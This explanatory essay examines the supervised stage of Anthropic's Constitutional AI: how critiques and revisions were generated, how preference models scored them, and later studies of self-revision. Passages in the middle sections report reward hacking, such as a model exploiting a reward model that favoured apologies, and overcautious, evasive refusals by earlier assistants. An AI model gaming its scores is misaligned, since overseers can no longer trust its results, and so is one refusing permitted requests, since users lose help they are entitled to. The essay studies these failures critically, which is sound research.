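# What the supervised stage of Constitutional AI shows about training on imperfect revisions

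## How did Constitutional AI train a model on its own revisions?

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model to avoid harmful answers, using a short list of written instructions in place of human judgements about harm. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published it in December 2022. In the first half of the method, the supervised stage, a model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticises its own answer and rewrites it. The researchers then train a model on the rewrites. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and it describes no step at which a person or a program checked that a rewrite was better than the answer it replaced. Yet crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) judged the model trained on those rewrites less harmful than the model that had written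 them. This seems surprising at first, because the unchecked rewrites came from a model known to give harmful answers.

The "constitution" is the list of instructions. Bai and colleagues chose the word partly to emphasize that anyone who builds a general AI system chooses principles to govern it, even if they stay hidden, and so may as well write them down. Anthropic began training its Claude models with the method in 2023, though by January 2026 it described its approach as having "evolved significantly since then".

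### The models Anthropic already had

Every model in the experiment began as a pretrained model, a network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the family of models, which came in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Each was trained on 400 billion tokens, or word fragments, mostly from filtered web pages and internet books. By late 2022 Anthropic had improved the pretraining, but 52 billion parameters was still the largest size. A pretrained model can continue a conversation, but it hasn't been trained to favor continuations that a person would find useful or safe.

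The standard way to turn such a model into an assistant was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version, which preceded Constitutional AI by some months. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible answers at each turn, and picked one. In some conversations they asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In others, called "red teaming", they tried to bait the model into saying something harmful and picked the *more harmful* answer. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, a second network that scores any answer by how likely people are to prefer it. They then trained the assistant, by trial and error over many prompts, to write answers that scored higher.

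The helpful-only model learned from the helpfulness choices alone. It follows instructions well, including ones it should decline. The HH ("helpful and harmless") model learned from both kinds of choice and serves as the comparison, showing the result of training on human labels of harm. For the Constitutional AI experiments, the researchers trained new versions of both models, starting directly from pretrained models.

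The HH model often answered sensitive questions with an evasive, canned line such as "I can't answer that", and it could then stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In the earlier paper, Bai and colleagues traced much of this to the data. If a flat refusal counts as the least harmful reply, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on. And because the red-teaming crowdworkers always picked the worse answer, the conversations drifted towards bad behaviour, and the model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful reply to a nasty request.

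A rewritten answer fills that gap by showing the wanted behaviour on the same prompt that produced the unwanted behaviour. One stated aim of Constitutional AI was to avoid evasive answers. The researchers also wanted to use AI to supervise AI with less human labour, to replace tens of thousands of labels, which no one can summarise, with a readable list of principles, and to change the training objective without collecting new labels.

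### One prompt, step by step

Bai and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a request for help in hacking into a neighbour's wifi. This is a red-team prompt, one written to draw out a harmful answer. They give it to the helpful-only model, which cheerfully agrees and recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. (The app is made up.)

The researchers then add a fixed instruction to the end of the conversation, in this case to identify specific ways in which the last response is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model writes a critique saying that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.

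The model then receives a second fixed instruction, which is to rewrite the response to remove any such content. Its revision calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and mentions the risk of legal trouble.

The same model, with the same parameters, writes the first answer, the critique and the revision, adding each to a single text. When it writes the revision, that text already contains the request, the first answer, the critique and the instructions to critique and revise, and any of these can influence what it writes.

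Finally, the researchers discard the first answer, the instructions and the critique, and put the revision directly after the original request. The result looks like an ordinary exchange in which someone asked for help with hacking and the assistant declined and explained why.

The result has the same format as the original exchange, so the researchers can apply the procedure again, this time having the model criticise and rewrite its first revision. Each prompt *x* gets a first answer *y*₀ and then four revisions, *y*₁ to *y*₄, each made from the version before it.

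Each round of critique and revision uses one of 16 principles written by the researchers. Each principle pairs a critique instruction with a matching revision instruction. Many are near-duplicates about harm in general, while others cover narrower concerns: suitability for young children, gender bias, help with crime, and replying more like a thoughtful friend or therapist would. Some have the model check whether anything was wrong, while others, like the one in the wifi example, presuppose that something was. The procedure draws a principle at random each round, independently of earlier draws, so principles can repeat. The chance that four rounds use four different principles is (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / 16⁴, or about two in three.

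Given only the instructions, the model sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision, or the reverse. The researchers addressed this with few-shot prompting, which means placing finished examples before the task so that the model continues the pattern. The paper's appendix gives five examples. Four concern harm: a man who wants to burn down his house for the insurance, a question about sexual consent, a plan to set fire to a boss's car, and a rant about people on welfare. The researchers added the fifth, about general relativity, for variety. In the car and welfare examples, the assistant's answer was already fine, so the critique is favorable and the "revision" repeats the answer word for word. These two examples showed the model that it could leave an answer unchanged. The examples weren't polished, and the critique in the insurance one includes the statement that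 arson "should be condoned".

### From revisions to a training set

The researchers needed a great many such exchanges to change a model's behaviour, so they started from 182,831 red-team prompts. People had written 42,496 of these in earlier red-teaming work. A pretrained model generated the other 140,335 after seeing a few examples, so more than three quarters of the prompts were synthetic. A prompt can be a partial conversation of several turns. At four revisions per prompt, that makes 731,324 revisions.

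A model trained only on these examples would see only objectionable requests and objections to them. The researchers therefore added 135,296 human-written prompts in which crowdworkers had asked for ordinary help, with two answers to each from the helpful-only model. These answers, which provided another 270,592 examples, were not critiqued or revised.

The paper describes the revisions used for training in two ways. In the overview near its beginning, the researchers fine-tune on the "final revised responses", which would mean only *y*₄. In the detailed account of the method, they fine-tune on revisions "from all revisional steps", which means *y*₁ to *y*₄. If all four revisions were used, the training set has just over a million examples, of which 73% are revisions and 27% are helpful answers. If only *y*₄ was used, there are 182,831 revisions and the same 270,592 helpful answers, so revisions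 make up 40% of the set.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes the first reading, in which the training example is the prompt with the last revision. The second reading, in which the revisions from every round were used, seems more likely. It appears where Bai and colleagues describe the procedure in detail, and it agrees with a side experiment in which they trained a series of models on revisions "up to and including the n-th", for n from 1 to 4. If every round was included, a quarter of the revisions had been through just one critique, and the model saw each red-team prompt with four different replies to imitate. Any judgement of the training data's quality would then have to cover the early revisions as well as the last ones.

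The helpful-only model wrote everything at temperature 1, which means that each token was drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities, with no extra weight on the most likely choices. This produces varied text, including an occasional odd or bad answer. Training ran for one epoch, a single pass through the data, at a constant learning rate half that of pretraining, with 1,024 sequences in each batch. If each example filled one sequence, a million examples would take roughly 980 updates to the network.

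The training is plain imitation. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on a smaller, chosen set of text. Each example adjusts the network's parameters to make the reply *y* more probable given the prompt *x*, token by token; formally, it increases log *p*(*y* | *x*). The data doesn't include the harmful first answer *y*₀, so the network never learns that one reply was worse than another. The data also omits the critique, and the finished model answers a red-team prompt directly, without first drafting and criticizing an answer.

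### The writer and the learner are different models

In the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, a helpful-only model wrote the first answers, the critiques and the revisions. A pretrained model that had written none of them was then finetuned on the revisions, which produced SL-CAI (supervised-learning Constitutional AI). The paper's abstract refers to finetuning "the original model" on the revised responses, which could suggest that the model was trained on its own revisions, but the body of the paper describes two different models.

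The helpful-only model and SL-CAI were each trained from a pretrained model, so SL-CAI is not a later version of the helpful-only model. The helpful-only model was trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of helpfulness, and SL-CAI was trained to imitate that model's revisions and helpful answers. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) rebuilt the method with freely available models and divided the work in the same way. An instruction-following version of Mistral 7B wrote the revisions, and the plain pretrained version learned from them.

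SL-CAI was less harmful than the helpful-only model that wrote its training data, but this compares two separately trained models, not one model before and after correction. Reinforcement learning on helpfulness had made the helpful-only model willing to go along with dangerous requests, and SL-CAI never had that training. It learned to be an assistant by imitating a data set in which the replies to harmful requests had already been rewritten. Bai and colleagues say they mixed in helpful answers to "retain helpfulness", though "retain" is a slightly odd word because a pretrained model is not yet an assistant. The 270,592 helpful answers were there to teach it to be helpful.

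In the second half of the method, the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, SL-CAI wrote pairs of answers to red-team prompts, and another model used a randomly drawn principle to judge which answer in each pair was less harmful. The researchers trained a preference model on these judgements and on human judgements of helpfulness. They then used its scores to train SL-CAI further by RL, which produced RL-CAI.

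### What people still supplied

Bai and colleagues accurately describe their method as using no human labels for harmlessness, but this description is easy to read too broadly.

People wrote the 16 principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. The few-shot examples showed the model what a critique and a revision should look like. Crowdworkers wrote the 42,496 human red-team prompts, which are not labels but did focus the procedure on requests meant to elicit harmful responses. The largest, though less visible, human contribution was the many judgements of helpfulness used to train the helpful-only model to follow instructions. The procedure depended on that skill, because the model had to act on requests such as "rewrite this to remove anything illegal". Bai and colleagues thought that a pretrained model with extensive prompting might eventually replace the helpful-only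 model, but they left the attempt to future work.

People did not judge individual revisions. The researchers noticed the bad critiques by reading samples, but they do not report using what they read to remove or correct training examples. An unverified revision here means one that went into the training data without any check that it improved on the original, and by their account that was true of all 731,324.

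Human judgements of harm were used afterwards to measure the results. Crowdworkers compared the finished models, and preference models trained on human choices, including choices about harm, scored the revisions.

### How the researchers scored answers and models

The experiments score answers on one scale and models on another. On both scales, a difference in score should translate into a probability of being preferred.

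A preference model scores a single answer. The number means nothing by itself: if one added 10 to every score, every prediction would stay the same. Only the gap between two answers counts. If answer A scores *d* points higher than answer B, the predicted probability that a person would prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

With no gap the formula gives 50%. With a gap of 1 it gives 73%.

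An Elo score rates a whole model. The system comes from chess, where it turns a record of wins and losses into a rating for each player. Here the "games" are conversations: a crowdworker chats with two models at once, sees one answer from each at every turn, and picks one. The researchers then find the set of ratings that best fits all the recorded choices. If model A's rating is *D* points above model B's, then

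P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

An Elo gap of 100 therefore means people prefer the higher-rated model's answers 64% of the time. (The earlier Anthropic paper prints this formula without the minus sign, so its *D* has to mean B's rating minus A's.) Again, only differences between ratings have meaning, so the researchers can set any one model's rating to zero.

The two formulas describe the same curve in different units. Setting them equal gives *D* = (400 / ln 10) × *d*, so one preference-model point equals about 174 Elo points. The two scales are conceptually interchangeable, as Bai and colleagues say in the earlier paper, but a preference-model score predicts what crowdworkers would choose, while an Elo score summarises what they did choose. The same paper reports that as RLHF training went on, crowdworkers' ratings of the models did not match the preference models' predictions.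 Preference models are also less reliable among high-scoring answers, where they have seen fewer examples. Neither scale measures harm directly. When Anthropic's researchers labelled a sample of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

In the Constitutional AI experiments, a preference model scored the revisions because it could easily rate many thousands of answers. The trained models' Elo scores came from human comparisons of their answers.

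## Did each round of revision make the answers less harmful?

Judging by preference model scores, the answers became less harmful on average at every round, though the evidence is much better for the first round than for the others. Bai and colleagues took helpful-only models' answers to a set of red-team prompts, plus four successive revisions of each, and scored all five versions with three preference models. Each had 52 billion parameters and was trained only on human choices, not AI judgements of harm. One was trained on harmlessness comparisons, one on helpfulness comparisons, and one on both.

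The harmlessness score and the combined score rose with every round of revision, while the helpfulness score fell. Bai and colleagues plotted these results as curves without printing the values, so the exact size of each change is unclear. The size matters because people would be expected to prefer the revision 52% of the time after a rise of 0.1 points, but 88% of the time after a rise of 2 points.

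The fall in helpfulness is less worrying than it sounds, because declining to explain how to hack a neighbour's wifi counts as unhelpful in the helpfulness comparisons. The first answers also had an advantage, since the model that wrote them had already been trained with reinforcement learning to score highly on helpfulness. But the score would also fall if the revisions had become vague or useless, and the curve can't show whether that happened.

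The rising combined score is not independent evidence that the answers became less harmful. The combined preference model was also trained to mark down unhelpful answers, but its training on red-team prompts came from the same harmlessness comparisons.

### Most of the visible change came in the first round

Bai and colleagues also read samples. They found that the original answer was often harmful and that the first revision "almost always removed most aspects of harmfulness". Later revisions sometimes improved the answer further, but the improvement was harder to see, and they call it minor in the paper's appendix. The example there is a request for tips on stealing from a grocery store, and the first revision removed the advice on stealing.

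The harmlessness score rose in each of the four rounds of revision, but the people reading the answers mostly noticed one improvement. Both observations could be right. The later rounds may have made small changes to nearly every answer, such as adding a firmer warning, or large changes to the few answers that the first revision had failed to fix.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round fixes 80% of the answers that are still harmful and never makes a harmless one harmful. Of 1,000 harmful first answers, 200 would still be harmful after one revision, 40 after two, 8 after three and one or two after four. The average score would improve every time, but someone comparing the second and third revisions for a few dozen prompts would probably see little difference. These later rounds would still be useful in a training set because they would remove the worst remaining examples. Rounds that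 only made good refusals sterner would be much less useful, even though they could raise the average score in the same way.

Later work on other tasks found a similar early flattening. In *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), an AI judge scored mental-health support conversations, and those below a quality threshold went back for further revision, up to four rounds in all. The share above the threshold rose substantially after the first revision and by progressively less after that. Going beyond one revision brought no statistically meaningful gain in the detailed scores. (Conversations that passed did not go back for revision, so the share that passed could only go up.)

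*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly revised its own answers on a question-answering test, the gains levelled off after the first pass. It recommends using the extra compute for new, independent answers or for outside checking. Unlike most red-team prompts, the test questions have correct answers, so the results are only loosely comparable to Constitutional AI.

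### More principles did not raise the scores

Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles available to the procedure and found no significant effect on the harmlessness score, though one might expect a longer list to catch more kinds of harm.

A longer list of principles did not produce higher scores, which suggests that the score did not keep rising from round to round mainly because later rounds drew new principles that pointed the model to different problems. Perhaps a second attempt with much the same instruction was enough. It is also possible that the preference model's scores barely reflected the narrower harms, such as gender bias, that some of the principles target.

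The researchers also wanted many principles because they expected them to produce more varied revisions, which would help in the RL stage, where a model improves by trying different answers. They report in a plot caption that diversity improved, but write in the main text that they did not study this quantitatively. The claim may rest on their reading of samples.

### The highest scores are the least reliable

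Bai and colleagues advise taking the rising scores "with a grain of salt", because preference-model scores become less calibrated at higher values. A preference model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each answer. For example, when it gives one answer a 73% chance of beating another, people should pick that answer about 73% of the time.

In their earlier paper on human feedback, Bai and colleagues tested how well preference model scores predicted people's choices by grouping pairs of answers by the gap between their scores. The predictions of a model trained only on helpfulness data matched people's choices very well. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident: people agreed with it a little more often than its score gaps implied. The scores were therefore quite trustworthy across the ordinary range.

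Preference models were less accurate at comparing good answers. When the researchers kept only pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. A later preference model agreed with people's choices 74% of the time on data collected mostly with an early model, 70% on data from a system that generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, and 67% on data from models trained by reinforcement learning. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one, but the researchers also blamed a shortage of high-scoring examples to learn from.

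That shortage was severe for harmlessness. The earlier paper lists 42,000 red-teaming comparisons collected with the early model, 2,000 collected with the system that kept the best of several answers, and none from the final phase, which used models trained by reinforcement learning. The preference data behind the revision scores came from the same period.

The preference model's scores are weaker evidence about the later rounds than about the first. The first revision usually replaces a harmful answer with a much less harmful one, and preference models can detect such a large difference fairly well. Bai and colleagues checked this on an outside collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The replies labelled harmful received significantly lower scores, even though the conversations were probably quite unlike the training data. From the second revision onwards,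 the preference model is often comparing one polite refusal with another, and its training data contained few such pairs.

### What happens when a learned score keeps rising

A related problem is overoptimization, in which a model trained to raise a learned score eventually gets worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. In an early experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large preference model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its choices (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). When they optimized answers against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

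One of their methods was to generate *n* answers and keep the highest-scoring one. For this method, the true gain *R* fitted the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Beyond that point, further selection does harm.

Anthropic's revisions differ from this setting because nobody selected them by their harmlessness scores. Selecting the top scorer tends to pick answers that the preference model has overrated by chance, and the revisions avoid that problem. But they may still move outside the range of the preference model's training data, which Gao and colleagues expected to be the main cause of the eventual decline. For example, a preference model might learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra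 length has stopped helping.

Repeated revision could also produce answers unlike those the preference model was trained on. That alone wouldn't explain a steady rise in scores, since the preference model's errors on such answers could go in either direction. The revision instructions would also have to push answers towards something the preference model overvalues. Stern moralising and evasion are plausible candidates.

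Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Chasing the Tail* that errors at the top of the scale matter. They calculated what happens when a learned score misranks only some of the answers. If the score reversed the order of the best answers, performance collapsed under strong optimisation. If it ranked the best tenth correctly and misjudged the rest, performance came close to the ideal at moderate levels of optimisation.

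The supervised stage does not train the model to maximise the score, so it is much less exposed to these errors. Wrongly ranking a fourth revision above a third does no damage if both go into the training set anyway. The mistake would matter more if a developer used the scores to choose which revision to keep.

Collecting more human comparisons would probably help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that, in a simplified setting, the true gain has a ceiling that grows roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this pattern well. Over that range the data grows 500-fold, while √(log *M*) grows by only about 40%.

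An experiment on essay editing comes closer to repeated revision, because it involved no training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 grade college application essays, suggest improvements and rewrite them, five times. Human annotators graded the same essays with the same rubric. GPT-3.5 gave its rewritten essays much higher scores than the annotators did, and the human scores dropped in the last round. According to the annotators, only grammar and punctuation kept improving. Their scores on the other criteria stopped rising after one round or fell in the last few. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human scores for its essays rose in later rounds.

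GPT-3.5's scores clearly differed from the annotators' when the judge and the writer could see the same earlier drafts and feedback. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, shown one essay at a time, gave scores similar to the human ones. This somewhat supports Anthropic's curve, because its scores came from separate preference models trained on human choices. Still, in Constitutional AI the same model wrote the critiques and the revisions in a shared text, so late revisions could drift toward answers that the model would rate higher than a human reader would.

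### Could the revisions have scored well by being evasive?

The preference models probably shared the bias that had made the HH model evasive. In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues write that their older instructions to crowdworkers likely produced a significant amount of data favouring evasiveness, and that preference models trained on it likely rewarded evasive answers. They later told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. But they used the new instructions only for comparing the trained models, and the preference models that scored the revisions were trained on the older choices.

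A revision could therefore have gained points by becoming less informative. Its helpfulness score would have fallen too, just as the curves show.

An outside audit gives some idea of the data the preference models had to learn from. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) labelled about 4,200 answers that counted as the more harmless choice in Anthropic's public data. Only 11.8% were acceptable, with the assistant refusing for safety reasons or explaining the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed in some way, such as misunderstanding the request or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. Such data would give a preference model many examples of useless answers being preferred to harmful ones, and relatively few good explanations of a refusal.

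*SEAL* (2024) reports contrary evidence from the same public data. Refusals made up 4.8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, which suggests no general preference for refusals. However, these figures combine the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and about 73% of the total is helpfulness data. People may well have rejected refusals to ordinary requests and preferred them on red-team prompts, in which case the two tendencies could cancel out.

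Evasion is a poor explanation for the first round's gain. The best evidence against it is that Bai and colleagues read the revisions and found them rarely evasive. The model was generally willing to discuss sensitive topics in a harmless way. If it had produced many canned refusals instead, they would have been easy to spot.

Subtler forms of the bias are harder to rule out. At an earlier stage of Anthropic's work, models trained against such scores recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Such advice can score well on harmlessness without being much use, even though it isn't a canned refusal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case in which a preference model learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The model in training exploited this until its training collapsed. A later revision that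 added another caution or dropped a useful detail could have scored higher in much the same way.

Counting refusals separately would help show how much they affect the harm scores. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) counts them separately because its harm scale places refusals in the lowest category, so a model that refuses often can look safe. Bai and colleagues don't report how many answers were evasive in each round of revision.

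### A rising average can hide bad revisions

Even a perfectly calibrated average would not show how many individual revisions made an answer more harmful. If 70% of revisions gained one point and 30% lost one, the average would still rise by 0.4 points. Bai and colleagues describe the revisions as "generally" more harmless than the original answers, but they do not report what share were worse. If 5% of the 731,324 revisions were worse than the versions they replaced, the training set could contain more than 36,000 such revisions.

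*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of AI agents that write and revise research reports, measures this directly with a "break rate", which tracks requirements that a report met before a revision but not after it. An AI judge decides whether each requirement is met, and two of the researchers agreed with at least 95% of its judgements in a small sample. A similar measure for Constitutional AI would count the revisions that introduced a new harm or spoiled an answer that was already fine.

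The preference models could give only a rough count of the revisions that failed to improve on the previous version. Averaging thousands of scores largely cancels their random errors, but those errors remain when comparing one particular revision with the last. On the earlier paper's test data, preference models disagreed with people's choices in roughly a quarter to a third of comparisons. To measure the failure rate reliably, people would have to compare a sample of revisions with the versions they replaced, and Bai and colleagues report no such comparison.

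## If the critiques were often wrong, why did the revisions still improve?

The revisions probably still improved because they did not depend much on the critiques. After each critique, the model received a separate instruction to remove the harmful content, and for a large model that instruction was nearly enough on its own. When Bai and colleagues left out the critique, large models' revisions scored about as well for harmlessness as they did with it. This result doesn't rule out that bad critiques can do damage, and later experiments on other tasks suggest that they can.

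### What was wrong with the critiques

Bai and colleagues read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model and found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". They don't say how many samples they read or give an error rate, so "often" could mean a fifth of the critiques or most of them.

The wording of the critique instructions encouraged overstatement. In four of the 16, the model had to give the "strongest argument" that the answer was harmful or could be better. With one instruction drawn at random in each of four rounds, about 68% of prompts would have received at least one of those four. Several other instructions were worded as if the answer was already known to be harmful. After the first revision had removed the harmful advice, the model still had to write three more critiques of an answer that was often already fine, so the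 share of bad critiques probably rose in later rounds, though the paper doesn't break them down by round.

The worked examples that the researchers added to keep the model from mixing up critiques and revisions may have had a useful side effect. Two of the five correct a harmful answer, and in both, the revision leaves out something the critique called for. In the insurance example, the critique faults the assistant for not mentioning the physical dangers of a house fire, and the revision doesn't mention them either. In the example about consent, the critique faults the answer for not ruling out sex with children, and the revision doesn't rule it out either. A model continuing this pattern would treat a critique as advice it didn't have to follow completely, which would make wrong critiques less dangerous. Nobody tested whether this happened.

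### One answer through four rounds

The paper's appendix includes one full sequence, in which a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model's first answer recommends going when the store is busy, taking small items such as candy, gum and batteries, and avoiding anything with a security tag.

In its first critique, the model correctly noted that its response gave practical advice for committing a crime. It also made a strained point about thefts of cheap items harming lower-income communities. The first revision didn't include that point. It removed all the advice, warned strongly against theft, and suggested assistance programs and food banks.

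In the second critique, the model called the new answer "perfect". It was told to revise anyway and returned almost the same text, changing "against the law" to "illegal" and adding a few words about the cost of groceries.

In the third critique, the model mistakenly wrote that the assistant should also point out that theft is illegal, which the answer already did in its first sentence. The third revision repeated that theft is illegal, added that it would harm other people and the user, and ended with "Please do not commit a crime."

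The fourth critique was that the talk of illegality "may be too intense for young children". Nothing in the conversation suggests a child was present. The procedure had evidently drawn the principle about suitability for young children. The fourth revision removed every mention of the law and told the user instead that stealing is wrong and can hurt people.

Only one critique identified a serious problem, and it came when the answer had one. Errors in later critiques made the answer sterner and then vaguer, but never brought back the advice on stealing. The fourth critique arguably did the most damage, because it led the model to delete a true and relevant fact. If revisions from every round went into the training set, as seems likely, the set included answers to this request both with and without a statement that theft is illegal.

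The researchers picked this example, so it can't show how common such errors were. But the young-children principle alone would have come up at least once for about 23% of prompts, or roughly 42,000, and young children wrote few of those.

### Revisions with and without a critique

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of the critiques by having models of various sizes revise their answers without critiquing them first. They compared these revisions with ones made after a critique, using a single 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on harmlessness comparisons.

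For small models, revisions made with critiques generally scored higher than those made without. For large models, the paper describes the same plot in slightly different ways. The main text reports no noticeable difference, while the caption describes the scores as similar but "always slightly better" with critiques. Both can be true if the gap was consistent but tiny. The paper's list of contributions states that critiques improve harmlessness, without mentioning model size, which is a fair summary only for the small models. The paper gives no values for any of these gaps.

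A small model may gain more because a critique lets it find the harm first and then use its own description of the problem to rewrite the answer. A large model can presumably recognise that advice on shoplifting is harmful without spelling out why. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found something similar on mathematics problems. Adding a self-critique step before revision helped in most settings, and it helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters most, raising its score on one standard test from 55.6% to 58.0%.

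The comparison covers only the revisions. Bai and colleagues used critiqued revisions for all their main results and do not report a model trained on direct revisions, so their paper doesn't show whether the critiques affected the finished model.

### The instruction to revise already named the harm

Fourteen of the 16 revision instructions name the kind of content that the model should remove or tone down, such as anything illegal, dangerous or racist. The other two ask for a tone suitable for children or like that of a caring friend or therapist. The model also has the user's request and the harmful answer in its context when it starts to revise, so it has everything it needs to fix the answer even if the critique is irrelevant.

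The red-team prompts also helped. The model's first answers to them were typically harmful, so when the first critique instruction presupposes some harm, there usually is some. The model can get the details of a critique wrong and still be right that the answer needs to change.

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can help it revise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and asked two models to improve them. In one test, telling the models only that the answer contained a problem raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 89.7% for the larger model and from 49.2% to 59.5% for the smaller one. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) likewise reports that models solved some mathematics problems they had failed in all four earlier attempts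 after being told only whether their answer was right or wrong. The warning was true in both experiments, whereas in Constitutional AI it was usually true in the first round and much less often afterwards.

This explanation works less well for the narrow principles. Suppose the first principle drawn for the grocery question had been the one about gender bias. The critique instruction would have been to give the strongest argument that the answer was misogynistic, and the revision instruction would have been to write a response without "any trace of misogyny or gender bias". Neither instruction mentions theft. The model might have removed the advice anyway, or left it in until a later round with a more suitable principle.

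### Equal averages do not make wrong critiques harmless

It is tempting to conclude from the large models' results that a wrong critique makes no difference. But the critiqued revisions followed a mixture of good and bad critiques, and their effects could have cancelled out. Suppose a share *p* of the critiques were accurate and raised the score by *a* on average, while the rest lowered it by *b*. The average effect of writing critiques would be

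*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If half the critiques were accurate, and accurate ones added 0.3 points while inaccurate ones took away 0.3, the average effect would be zero. It would also be zero if the model ignored its critiques. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to sort the critiques by accuracy, or give the model wrong ones on purpose and measure the effect, but they report doing neither.

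A preference model could also miss some of the benefit of critiques. In their main experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the models feedback that explained how to fix a planted error. The feedback was accurate because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback on it. With it, the larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors, up from 86.3%, and the smaller model fixed 77.9%, up from 42.7%. The smaller model gained far more, as in Anthropic's comparison, but the larger model's gain still removed about two thirds of the failures it had without feedback.

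An AI judge often failed to notice when a revision had fixed an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error, and asked a stronger model to choose between that revision and the one written without feedback. The judge chose the corrected revision 80.9% of the time when the smaller model had written both, but only 54.6% of the time when the larger model had. It often missed errors that the larger model had also missed without feedback.

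The planted errors were subtle, such as a swapped cause and effect or a missing condition in a database command. Advice on stealing is much easier to spot, and Anthropic's preference model was trained on human choices, so it may miss different things. Still, if an accurate critique sometimes led a large model to remove a subtle harm, the preference model might have scored the revision only slightly higher.

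### What happens when researchers change the critique

The missing control is to change only the content of the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) did this for writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote first drafts that averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a writing test graded by an AI evaluator. The model then revised the same drafts after receiving different kinds of feedback.

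| Feedback before the revision | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| A critique written for a different draft | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| A critique from a large model with no special training | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| A matching critique from a specially trained critic | 75.11 | +2.78 |

A critique of the wrong draft cut the gain from 0.97 to 0.55 points. The difference is small but probably real, because repeated runs of the unrevised model varied by only about 0.1 points. The misleading critiques did some harm, but the revisions were still better on average than the drafts. This looks a lot like the grocery example, in which the instruction to revise produced most of the improvement and a bad critique reduced it slightly.

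The matching critique did much better, but it came from a critic trained for this job. Kim and colleagues rewarded the critic when it found a real weakness, when Qwen3-8B followed its advice, and when the draft improved as intended. Anthropic's model had no such training and worked from instructions and a few examples. The better comparison for Constitutional AI is the large model that also lacked this training, which had about 15 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B. Its critiques added only about half a point to what Qwen3-8B could do without a critique.

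Other evidence suggests that a poor critique can be much worse than none. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared critics on five tasks, including dialogue and summarization. When models revised their answers without a critique, GPT-4 preferred the revision to the original at a rate of 72.6%. With critiques from five models that had no extra training in critiquing, the rate ranged from 63.6% to 75.8%, and three of the five did worse than no critique. The spread was wider on dialogue, the task closest to Anthropic's, where the weakest critic lowered the rate from 75.2% to 53.9% and the best raised it to 83.5%. Once trained to write critiques that led to better revisions, all five critics beat the no-critique rate overall.

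The dialogue result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply ignore bad critiques. It is still compatible with Anthropic's comparison, in which the same model wrote the critique and the revision. Errors in a model's own critiques may barely affect what it was going to write, whereas another model's critique can lead it to write a different revision.

### Better critiques did not always produce better revisions

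Kim and colleagues tested whether better critiques led to better revisions by replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion, while the same model revised the same drafts. An AI judge rated the larger critic's critiques higher in all five comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.33 on a ten-point scale. The revisions gained 0.02 to 0.15 points. In two of the five comparisons, the revising model followed the larger critic's advice less closely than the smaller one's.

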